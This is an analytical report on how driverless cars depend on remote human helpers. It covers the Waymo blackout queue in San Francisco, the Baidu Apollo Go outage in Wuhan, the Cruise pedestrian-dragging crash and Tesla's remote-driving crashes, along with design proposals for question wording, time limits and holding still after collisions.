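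A clearer version would ask what the helper can see, one item at a time: "Are the red lights on this bus flashing?" and "Is a stop arm out?" The software could then apply the traffic rule itself, and the car would pass only if both answers were "No." A helper who overlooked the lights might still notice the stop arm. Two questions take longer than one, but a car already stopped behind a school bus can wait a few more seconds.

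Each question also needs a third option, "I cannot tell". The NTSB quotes the question and the reply but does not list the choices on the helper's screen, so it is unclear whether the helper had this option. A helper who can answer only "Yes" or "No" has to guess when the light looks dark or is half-hidden, and the car receives that guess in the same form as a confident answer. Choosing "I cannot tell" should keep the car where it is and bring new images or a second helper.

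Helpers will choose "I cannot tell" only if it does not count against them. Waymo wrote in its letter that it measures helpers on "correctness and handling time" and instantly decertifies those who make a mistake until they have retrained. Nothing published suggests that the helper in Michigan was hurrying. But scoring "I cannot tell" as a failure to answer would encourage guessing, and always scoring it as correct would make it the safest reply to any difficult question. A fairer system would have reviewers look at the same images afterwards and judge whether they were clear enough to answer the question.

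The screen could also show what the car will do after each answer. In Austin, a "No" let the car proceed, but the question read like a request to label a picture. A helper who saw "If you answer No, the car will pass the bus" would have had good reason to check the stop arms again.

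## Fleets that stopped and waited in San Francisco and Wuhan

A driverless car that asks for help usually gets an answer within seconds, but help can fail for a whole fleet at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights, and Waymos waited at dark intersections because so many were asking for help at once that they had to queue for a helper. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan, China, during a system failure. These cars had probably lost contact with the company's computers, so extra helpers could have done little for them.

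### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

The power cut began with a fire at a substation and affected nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns, but sometimes a car first asks a remote helper to confirm that it may go. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, that the cars wait for the reply to avoid entering an intersection when they shouldn't. This check is an exception, because Waymo's cars can usually keep driving while they wait for an answer.

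The first lights failed at about noon, and the cars handled the outage for several hours. At about 5 p.m. their requests for help began to rise far above the normal volume, and the answers slowed. Waymo doesn't explain why the surge came so late, but nightfall is one possible reason, since the sun sets just before five in San Francisco in late December. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and began parking the cars or calling them back. It resumed most rides the next day.

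The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of them were in the affected area at some point and had 1,593 stoppages there, nearly two per car. California counts a stoppage when a car stands still for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% of the stoppages ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo knew of 62 cars that its roadside crews or tow trucks had to retrieve and two that police or firefighters moved, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). KQED and SFCTA, the county's transportation agency, wrongly put the number of stalled cars above 1,500, apparently because they counted each stoppage as a separate car.

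The count of 1,593 stoppages is only a rough measure of the problem, because Waymo says some had other causes, such as heavy traffic, and the count leaves out waits shorter than two minutes. Even if all of them had happened at dark signals, there would have been fewer than one for every four signals crossed, so the software evidently handled most of the intersections without a long wait. The long waits at the rest were still enough to help jam the streets.

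The Voice of San Francisco reports that the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor tried the company's executives instead and got through almost at once. According to SFCTA, stalled Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Koopman, quoted in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, thought the trouble looked like an "operational management failure".

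### How the queue grows

Waymo has not published how many requests came in or how many helpers were answering them, so this illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose 20 helpers each take 30 seconds per request, so together they clear 40 requests a minute. If 60 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute and reaches 600 after half an hour. A car that asks at that point waits 15 minutes while the helpers clear the 600 requests ahead of it. The table also shows what happens if arrivals then drop to 20 a minute.

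| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a car that asks now |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | 2 minutes |
| 10 | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 30 (surge ends) | 600 | 15 minutes |
| 45 | 300 | 7.5 minutes |
| 60 | 0 | None |

Cars that ask for help four minutes into the surge already wait two minutes, long enough for California to count a stoppage. Delays continue for half an hour after the surge ends. Every helper still takes 30 seconds per request throughout, so a manager who looked only at handling times would miss the delays.

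A long queue also makes answers stale. A car with an age limit on answers would discard a reply based on pictures from 15 minutes ago and ask again, so the helper's work would not shorten the queue. Helpers need live video, and the system should delete requests from cars that have already driven on.

### Why so many cars ask at once

A small team can normally serve a large fleet because cars get stuck at different times and for unrelated reasons. Suppose the cars in the illustration send an average of 20 requests a minute, independently of each other. Helpers then receive about 600 requests in half an hour, seldom more than 50 above or below that. Chance alone will almost never produce the 1,800 requests of the surge, but a blackout can, because it gives every car in the area the same reason to ask.

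Each answer may also lead to another request, since a car that gets through one dark intersection soon reaches the next. Meanwhile, the waiting cars hold up traffic. Other Waymos behind them encounter a stopped vehicle and drivers pulling out around it, a situation that makes a robotaxi ask for help.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he noticed some robotaxis blocking others in pictures of the blackout. He points out that helpers may have to free such cars in a particular order. If three Waymos stand in a line, answering the third does nothing until the first has moved, even if the third asked first. He also says he has seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests across the industry, which can make delays spiral well beyond what a shortage of helpers would cause.

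Smith was speculating about Waymo's case, and he listed other possible causes, including a lost wireless connection and cars that rejected the helpers' advice. Waymo's account suggests that the overload was the cause, but it doesn't show whether the company also managed the queue badly. Waymo has since told the city that it was creating a kind of triage system for operational problems.

### Reducing the overload

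Helpers can save the most time by answering once for many cars, since an answer about whether the lights at an intersection are dark applies to every car there. If the 60 requests a minute come from 15 intersections, and one answer covers an intersection for five minutes, helpers give 15 answers in that time instead of 300. Waymo can now mark a whole region as blacked out, which tells the cars why the lights are off and reduces the number of requests.

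However, a shared answer is suitable only for facts that are the same for every car. Each car still has to check for itself whether the cross traffic has stopped, because that changes from moment to moment. A mistake in a shared answer also reaches every car at once. Power may return to one street before the next, so a car should drop the answer as soon as its cameras detect a lit signal.

A time limit on waiting would keep any car from standing at an intersection for 15 minutes. After, say, one minute without a reply, the car would take a default action. In the illustration, helpers could still answer 40 of the 60 requests that arrive each minute, and the other third of the cars would use the default. The right default depends on the question. A car at a dark signal can reasonably treat it as a four-way stop, but a car facing a school bus whose signals may be on has to stay put. The car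 must also withdraw its question when it acts on the default, or a late "go ahead" could reach it at the next intersection.

Even if the default is good enough when nobody replies, a check that takes a few seconds may be worth making for a small gain in safety. The same check is not worth blocking a street for a quarter of an hour, so it makes sense to ask less as the queue gets longer. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was young and is now adjusting them to the size of its fleet. In the illustration, either cutting requests by a third or hiring 50% more helpers would stop the queue from growing.

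Asking for help less often during a blackout is seriously risky, though, because intersections are harder to cross then. Police directed traffic by hand at some San Francisco intersections that day, and treating those as four-way stops would have been wrong. It seems safest to drop only the routine question about whether the light is dark and let cars keep asking about anything else that looks unusual.

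Reserve helpers make the most difference if they start early. Ten more would raise the capacity in the illustration to 60 requests a minute. If they start five minutes into the surge, the backlog stays at 100 and a new request waits less than two minutes. If they start after half an hour, it stays at 600 and the wait is ten minutes. Waymo has added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, which should help it react sooner. It could also stop taking new passengers sooner. In December, Waymo suspended service almost an hour after the surge began. Its incident response manager, Sam Cooper, later told the city that the company had wanted riders to reach their destinations.

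Cooper was speaking at a hearing of San Francisco supervisors, the city's legislators, on 2 March 2026. He said that Waymo had improved its ability to add staff in an emergency, but he could not say how many people it had added. One supervisor, Bilal Mahmood, asked how Waymo could justify depending on helpers in the Philippines during an emergency in San Francisco. Waymo's Chinmay Jain replied that the helpers' location had made no difference. Jain is very probably right, because the extra network delay is tiny compared with a wait of minutes.

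The missing staff numbers are a better reason for doubt, because without them nobody outside Waymo can judge whether it could cope with the next blackout, let alone an earthquake. Another supervisor, Myrna Melgar, told KQED afterwards that the company's support seemed adequate for ordinary days but not for a disaster. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, an academic at George Mason University, argues that governments need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote help. A sensible first rule would make companies show how quickly they can add helpers.

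### The Wuhan outage

Extra helpers are useful only if the cars can reach them. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, had more than 1,000 cars in Wuhan. Police there began receiving reports of stationary robotaxis at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Some had stopped in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing (TechNode, 2026). A traffic officer in a video cited by Reuters said at least 100 cars had stopped. Police said nobody was hurt.

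Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that passenger Lu Guanggu's car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of Wuhan's Third Ring Road. Lu called customer service repeatedly and got no answer. After about half an hour, the car played a recorded message citing a "network issue". Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system had responded, and a 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. Videos from that night showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped robotaxis.

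Other passengers varied in how easily they could reach help. One pressed the emergency button several times, was cut off each time, and called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Another reached an agent within seconds and got out, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

The police gave only a preliminary finding of "system failure", and FintecDaily noted in September that Baidu had still not disclosed a specific cause. The best available account is that the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered their minimal risk stop. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published 100 days after the outage, states this as fact but doesn't identify its source. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a lost connection was more likely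 than a fault in the driving software because so many cars had stopped together. The recorded message in Lu's car also fits this explanation. But a bad software update or a faulty command from the cloud could also stop many cars at once, so the cause remains uncertain.

If the explanation is correct, the cars stopped because they could not reach Baidu, whether or not they needed help. Zhu said they should ideally have pulled over, as Waymo says its own cars can when they lose their connection.

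After the outage, Baidu suspended its Wuhan service and regulators stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles across China, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Regulators finished a safety review of the whole industry in late June and then gradually resumed issuing permits, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Apollo Go was back in three Wuhan districts by early August. OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026) adds that the authorities have proposed a road safety law with specific duties for driverless vehicles and their makers.

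The most relevant part of the response is a draft safety standard from June, which Internet Info Agency (2026) describes as China's first mandatory one for vehicles at automation Levels 3 and 4. It should take effect in July 2027. According to the 凤凰网 commentary, it requires a vehicle to handle the situation sensibly with its own systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. This would rule out a design in which the car stops wherever it is and leaves the rest to a helper. It would apply to San Francisco's problem as well as Wuhan's, because remote assistance has also failed a car that waits 15 minutes for an answer.

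### Whether a car stopped in a lane is safe

SAE International's definition of the minimal risk condition allows a vehicle to stop in its path, as the Wuhan cars did. Smith has spent four years trying to get the organisation to add a minimum standard that would disqualify some stops. If a car keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for a helper, he would call it Level 4. If it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label, because the car depends on someone else to move it out of the way.

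By this test, the length of the wait matters, because a human driver might well hesitate for ten seconds at a dark intersection but would not sit there for 15 minutes.

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) criticises the reasoning behind the stop. Designers assume that a car which moves less is less likely to crash, and that everyone else can adapt to a stationary vehicle. The first assumption is usually true, but the second fails if the car is in front of an ambulance or on a ramp where it hides the road ahead from other drivers. In one of the paper's examples, about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach in 2023 and blocked the narrow streets. In another, Waymos in Austin pulled over in bad weather, as designed, and partly blocked traffic.

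Tandon and colleagues make a good case that stopping can do harm, but their examples can't show how often it does. They collected incidents that drew public attention, and nobody reports the many stops that prevented a crash. At least two of the eleven incidents in their table also involved cars that kept moving when they should have stopped. One had driven through emergency scenes and into fallen wires, and the other drove away from police during a traffic stop.

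There is a strong case for stopping anyway when the car itself is faulty. A car with unreliable sensors would need them to change lanes and reach the shoulder, and Tandon and colleagues accept that such a car should stop as soon as possible. On most city streets, a stationary car can also do less damage than a moving one, and someone can tow it away later. A rule that punished every stop in a lane would encourage companies to make their cars drive on through scenes the cars cannot interpret, which is dangerous. For example, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymos drove into closed freeway lanes 11 times between 1 October and 9 November 2026, although nobody was hurt.

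The right choice therefore depends on what has failed and where the car is. If the Wuhan cars had lost only their connection, their cameras and driving software still worked, and they could have looked for an exit or a hard shoulder. In that case, stopping in the fast lane of an elevated road at night was a poor choice, as the rear-end collisions suggest. If their sensors had failed, stopping there might have been the least bad option.

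In San Francisco, the cars could have treated a short pause differently from a long one. Waiting at the stop line for a few seconds is ordinary caution, but once it is clear that no answer is coming soon, the car should use its default or find somewhere to park. At least some of the cars were able to pull over and park, since Waymo told its fleet to do so when it suspended service that evening.

### When a police officer needs the car to move

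The person who most needs a stuck car to move is sometimes standing next to it. Early on 1 March 2026, a Waymo was collecting a passenger near the scene of a mass shooting in Austin. It tried to make a U-turn and stopped sideways across the road, in front of an ambulance. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* reconstructs what happened from a bystander's video:

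1. Bystanders shout at the car to move, and it stays where it is.
2. About 30 seconds into the video, a police officer arrives and scans a QR code on the car to contact Waymo.
3. About 30 seconds later, the officer is able to get into the driver's seat.
4. The officer and Waymo's staff take nearly another minute to switch off the automated driving, and the officer drives the car into a parking garage.

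Waymo says the episode lasted less than three minutes. The ambulance took another route, and the police said there were no serious consequences. The procedure worked but was slow for an emergency. Much of that time went to the handover after the officer had reached Waymo.

AB 1777, a California law passed in 2024, requires companies to run a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds, starting on 1 July 2026. That is a huge improvement on 53 minutes, but the rule limits only how long the call takes to be answered, not how long the car takes to move. Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief in San Francisco's fire department, told the March hearing that even when firefighters get through, the remote staff sometimes cannot move the vehicle. This will always be a risk when remote staff can only advise the car, because it may find no path that it accepts. The responder then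 needs a quick way to take over by hand, and a time limit on that step would be at least as useful as the limit on the call.

Waymo told the supervisors that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. Companies should have separate staff for the hotline and the cars' requests, so that a fire chief's call does not wait behind requests from 800 robotaxis.

Phoning about one car at a time works poorly when hundreds are stuck. AB 1777 also lets emergency services mark an area that driverless cars must avoid, which can keep a whole fleet away with one message. The city's fire and emergency departments had asked Waymo to connect their "avoid the area" notices to its software, but Cooper would not commit to that at the hearing.

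A car that understood a police officer's hand signals might not need a phone call. On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed a recall of all 4,488 of its robotaxis because they sometimes failed to stay stopped when police were directing traffic by hand. According to Rivers, it had already fixed the fault with a software update. Tandon and colleagues describe an experimental system that recognised traffic controllers' gestures in about 0.6 seconds and was right almost 97% of the time, which means it misread about one signal in 33. But they tested it in controlled conditions with a limited set of gestures, and gestures are harder to recognise in smoke or rain.

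Hogan raises awkward cases, such as a car losing sight of the officer, or someone who isn't an officer waving it through a red light. It is reasonable to send cases like these to a helper, but if the helper approves a crossing and the officer then raises a hand, the car has to obey the officer, who can see the whole intersection and has legal authority over it. The car must recognise that signal by itself, because the helper may already have moved on to the next request.

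## Moving again after a crash at Cruise and Waymo

A car that is blocking an ambulance should move quickly, but moving may do far more harm than staying if the car has just hit somebody. On 2 October 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and stopped. Almost at once, it set off again to clear the lane while the woman was still underneath it. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica and stayed in its lane until a helper directed it to the kerb.

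### Nine seconds in San Francisco

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how it had dealt with regulators after the crash, and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed both firms' reports with the California Public Utilities Commission.

At about 9:29 p.m., the empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were crossing Market Street side by side. A woman was walking across the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She had passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which also hit her. The Nissan's driver fled. The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit her. They come from Exponent, except for the time the helpers connected, which *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) takes from the law firm's report.

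| Time from impact | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the woman without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 s | The car sends its first braking and steering commands | 19.1 mph |
| 0 s | The car's front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
| 1.78 s | The car stops | 0 mph |
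| 1.83 s | The car moves off to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 s | A wheel slips because her body resists the movement | Moving |
| Within 5 s | Remote helpers connect | Moving |
| 5.8 s | The car registers mismatched wheel speeds and begins to stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good, about 20 feet further on | 0 mph |

The woman survived with severe injuries. Koopman and Exponent disagree about the first impact. Exponent concluded that the car may not have been able to avoid it, but also calculated that braking at −0.78 seconds would have avoided it. Stanford CIS (2024) cautions that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted. However, Exponent's finding on the second movement was unfavorable to its client, as it wrote that an attentive human driver would have noticed some sort of impact and would not have driven on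 without investigating.

### Why the car pulled over

Cruise had programmed its cars to choose between two responses to a collision, pulling over out of traffic or staying put. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the choice depended on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Exponent traced the wrong choice through these steps:

1. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors could detect little of the woman except one raised leg.
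2. The collision software relied on her last tracked position, which was wrong and put her beside the car instead of in front of it.
3. The software therefore classified the crash as a side impact, which called for a stop in the outermost lane. A frontal impact would have called for an emergency stop.
4. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane mislabelled, so the software rejected the spot and looked for another.

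Correcting either the impact location or the map would probably have kept the car still. Better pedestrian recognition might not have, because the collision software already treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible person, and the car's rules still let it drive after possibly hitting one.

Clearing the lane is a sensible response to most minor collisions. But it is dangerous if somebody is under the car, and the software started the manoeuvre before anyone had checked for this. The car stopped because the woman's body made one wheel turn differently from the others, which the software mistook for a mechanical fault. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

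Koopman suspects that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic influenced the design. The city had been pressuring Cruise over congestion and obstructed emergency crews.

### What the remote helpers knew

Cruise's helpers were contractors in Arizona. Within seconds of the crash, the car sent them a three-second, low-resolution clip with sound, according to Luu's notes on the report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. They also connected to the car's video and audio, apparently with a slight delay. One helper later told a Cruise interviewer they saw the "ped flung onto hood of AV" and said that "you could see and hear the bumps". Another said the car "was already pulling over to the side". Quinn Emanuel could not interview either helper, so these accounts come only from the interviewer's notes.

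Cruise gave differing accounts of when the helpers connected. Its chief operating officer wrote the next morning that the car had moved "before RA [remote assistance] connection". Two weeks later, Cruise told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that helpers were connected during the movement but gave input only after the final stop. Koopman's timeline supports the DMV version, though the movement had probably begun before anyone connected. Either way, the car's software started the movement without requesting human input.

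If the car had stayed where it first stopped, a helper would have been looking at the scene about three seconds later. Cruise said its helpers answered more than 98% of sessions within three seconds, according to Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*. The left-side camera captured the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, although it is unclear whether helpers had that view. Even a helper who had only seen her hit the bonnet and heard the bumps would have had good reason to keep the car there. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely.

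The car then had to stay still for much longer than a helper needs to look at a video. At 9:37 p.m., emergency crews spoke to a helper through the car and asked Cruise to keep it in place. Firefighters used heavy rescue tools to free the woman. Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise had called the emergency services, though a bystander called them about two minutes after the crash.

The helpers' knowledge also spread slowly within Cruise. The company first rated the crash as minor because the remote assistance team had described it as a "minor collision". At 3:45 a.m., an engineer who had looked at the helpers' session data told colleagues that the car had driven on, apparently with the woman underneath.

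### The recall and the end of Cruise's robotaxis

Cruise recalled the collision software on all 950 of its driverless systems in November 2023 and said the updated software would have kept the car still on 2 October. The filing describes the remedy only as an update to the collision software and does not mention waiting for a helper. The update may have fixed the error for a pedestrian lying low in front of the car, but another misreading could still have led a car to pull over when it shouldn't.

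Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that, with the old software, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven a little over five million miles in total, so at that rate it had at most about a one-in-two chance of encountering the problem by then. A company can't rely on road experience to expose a fault this rare, but a rule that makes the car wait after a collision doesn't require anyone to have foreseen the fault.

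The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, mainly because it believed that Cruise had not disclosed the second movement. More than 100 employees knew about it before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had probably tried to show the DMV the full video over a poor internet connection but had never mentioned the dragging aloud. It blamed poor leadership and found no proof of intent to mislead. Also on 3 October, a Cruise manager told an analyst at the CPUC, the utilities commission, that the car had immediately stopped and contacted remote assistance, although it had in fact moved again after stopping and dragged the woman.

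Cruise withdrew its driverless cars across the United States, and GM replaced nearly all of Cruise's management, Fortune (2024) reports. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise resumed driving with human supervisors in May 2024, but GM stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

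### A Waymo that waited in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo was driving at 17 mph past a line of cars near a primary school in Santa Monica. A nine-year-old girl got out of one of the cars and ran between two of them into the road. The Waymo braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, then got up and walked to the kerb.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that the car stopped in its lane almost immediately after the collision. A helper in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, where it stayed until police arrived. The girl had minor injuries and did not need to go to hospital.

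This was the right order of events, and the delay in clearing the lane seems a minor drawback. But it was a much easier case than Cruise's, because the girl had walked away and anyone with a view of the kerb could have seen where she was. The NTSB does not say how long the car waited, what the helper checked or whether the software would have moved without an answer. NHTSA is separately investigating Waymo's response after the impact, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

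### Holding still until someone confirms

The two crashes suggest that after an unexplained event, the agent should hold still until someone confirms that moving is safe. This is usually worth the delay. If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a city lane for 30 seconds while a helper looks, then waiting is worthwhile whenever the chance that somebody is under the car exceeds 1 in 10,000. The chance is far higher for a car that has just hit a pedestrian and lost track of her.

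Deciding which events count as unexplained is difficult. Cruise's software classified the crash as a side impact and acted on that classification, so a rule that applied only when the software's confidence was low might never have stopped the car. The rule therefore needs a simple trigger that does not depend on how the software classifies the crash, such as contact with anything that might be a person. A tracked pedestrian disappearing close to the car should also trigger it, and so should a wheel meeting resistance on a flat road.

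Koopman argues that the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be under the car, should be unambiguous before the car moves. A helper who confirms that the car can move should therefore have to say where the person is now, not just that the path ahead is clear. "I can't see anyone" is not enough, because the cameras may not cover the space under the car. Helpers also make mistakes, as when one gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus 11 days before the Santa Monica crash. If the helper can't say where the person is, the car should wait for someone at the scene to look underneath.

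### When staying put is more dangerous

The rule fails when the car stops somewhere dangerous. A car that stops on a railway crossing after an unexplained bump should normally drive off the tracks at once, because a train may arrive before a helper answers. If the car has hit a person there, moving and staying could both be fatal. It should probably still move if a train is close, since the train would hit both the car and anyone beneath it. If no train is in sight, the car should stay still while the helper gets the railway to stop trains.

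In a live motorway lane, the main danger to a stopped car is being hit from behind. When Cruise recalled its software again in August 2024, its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* warned that unexpected braking could lead a close-following driver to hit the car. A car standing still in a fast lane has a similar problem. Suppose it has scraped a lorry, and there is a 1 in 200 chance that another vehicle will hit it during a 30-second wait but only a 1 in 100,000 chance that somebody is underneath. If the two outcomes are about equally bad, the car should move to the hard shoulder immediately. If it had instead hit somebody standing beside a broken-down car, the chance of somebody being underneath would be much higher and the choice much harder.

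Even with an ambulance behind it, the car should wait for the crew to check underneath, since they can confirm that nobody is trapped better than a helper could from a camera. If the patient is under the car, the crew may want it to stay, as the crews in San Francisco did. But if the ambulance is on its way to somebody else and the crew can see that nobody is trapped, the car should move as soon as they say so.

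These exceptions need to be narrow, because Cruise's pull-over rule also began as a reasonable exception, meant to move stopped cars out of the way because they are a hazard. An agent should move without confirmation only if staying is likely to cause serious harm before an answer can arrive. It should creep the shortest distance that gets it out of danger and stop at the first resistance. Cruise's car took five seconds to stop after its wheel slipped. At 2 mph, a car that stopped within one second would travel less than a metre, which could still injure someone but is far better than 20 feet.

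The car also has to be right about where it is. A map can show that it is on a railway crossing or a motorway, but a map error helped cause Cruise's car to move. Before using an exception, the car should check for the rails or fast traffic with its cameras.

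## Remote driving of Tesla robotaxis and Seoul delivery robots

If a car has stopped safely but its software rejects every path a remote helper suggests, the helper's advice cannot get it moving again. At a company like Motional, someone may then have to travel to the car, while Tesla allows a helper to drive it out remotely. Delivery robots in Seoul reportedly rely on remote driving much more routinely, with staff steering them across every road.

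### Tesla's last resort

Tesla told Senator Markey in a March 2026 letter that its remote helpers take direct control of a car only after everything else has failed. They first try milder measures, such as advising the car, changing its route, restarting its systems or nudging it a short distance forwards or backwards. A helper can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph if the car's software grants access. Tesla says this lets helpers move a badly placed car out of the way without waiting for first responders or Tesla's field staff.

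According to the letter, the car must also be stationary when direct control begins, which is stricter than the 2 mph rule, and the system checks the connection and the car's health before it accepts any commands. These are sensible precautions against a bad connection or a faulty car, but Tesla does not mention any check that would stop the car before a helper drives it into something.

Remote driving has become more important to Tesla since 3 September 2026, when it began commercial Cybercab service in Austin. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the Cybercab has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. The police officer who drove a Waymo out of an ambulance's way in March could not have moved a Cybercab using ordinary controls.

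### Five crashes and no crash rate

Tesla has reported five crashes while a remote helper was driving, according to *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026). *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a post on an analyst's blog, still counts five through the end of September.

| Date and place | Situation | What the car hit | Speed |
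|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The car would not move forward | A kerb, then a metal fence | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | A safety monitor in the car asked for help with navigation | A temporary construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | The car had stopped on a dead-end road | A tree stump hidden on a grassy slope | 2 mph |
| August 2026, Dallas | The car had stopped between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV | The SUV | 0.4 mph |
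| August 2026, Austin | The car was in an alley between a utility pole and a dumpster | The dumpster | About 1 mph |

The crashes from May onwards damaged only property. The two earlier cars had a safety monitor on board but no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

Both of those earlier crashes happened before Tesla wrote to Markey. He had asked for a description of every crash in which remote helpers played a part, and Tesla left that question out of its reply. The public did not learn that helpers had been driving until May 2026, when Tesla stopped redacting its crash descriptions, as Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* explains. The January crash also seems inconsistent with remote driving as a last resort, because the monitor had only asked for help with navigation. Tesla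 may have tightened its rule afterwards.

Lambert correctly points out that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but those reports cover only crashes, and a takeover that goes well leaves no public record. Calculating a crash rate requires the total number of takeovers, and Tesla also skipped Markey's question about that. If helpers had taken over 50 times, the rate would be an alarming one crash in ten takeovers, but with 5,000 takeovers it would be one in a thousand, which might be respectable for cars that were already stuck in awkward places.

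The blog Motorhead puts the distance covered by Tesla's fully driverless cars at nearly 2 million miles by the end of September, but nobody outside Tesla knows how much of that a remote helper drove. The blog also notes that none of more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox describes a remote person driving. This is expected, because those companies' helpers cannot drive the cars, and it doesn't show how often their advice contributed to a crash.

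The reports are more useful for showing how remote driving goes wrong. All five cars hit a stationary object, so the helpers either misjudged a gap or did not see the object. A driver in the car might also have hit the hidden stump, but hitting a metal fence or a construction barricade is harder to excuse.

The last three crashes were also much slower than the first two. A car has about 20 times as much kinetic energy at 9 mph as at 2 mph, but five crashes are too few to tell whether Tesla's helpers have become more careful or were in tighter spaces. Even at 10 mph, a car can do serious harm to a person. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco did so at no more than 7.7 mph.

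### Handing control over and back

Wolf and Diermeyer (2025), in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, asked nine experts to lay out a remote operation from start to finish on a blank timeline. Each had worked with remotely operated vehicles for at least a year. Five of them planned a case of remote driving, and their combined answers give the following sequence:

1. The car recognises a problem, notifies a helper and brings itself to a safe stop.
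2. The helper studies the scene.
3. The helper takes over, using one of the control methods that the car offers, and the car approves.
4. The helper drives. The car follows the commands, monitors them and can intervene if something goes wrong.
5. The helper brings the car back to a safe state and asks it to resume driving itself.
6. The car checks whether it is confident enough to do so and approves the request.
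7. The car drives on while the helper watches, and then the two disconnect.

One expert added that the car must signal to the helper when self-driving is available again. Without that signal, the helper has to guess and may try to return control to software that is still stuck.

Starting and ending remote driving in a safe state makes the handovers much less dangerous. A second in which neither side is driving has no effect on a stationary car, but it could put a moving car in the wrong lane.

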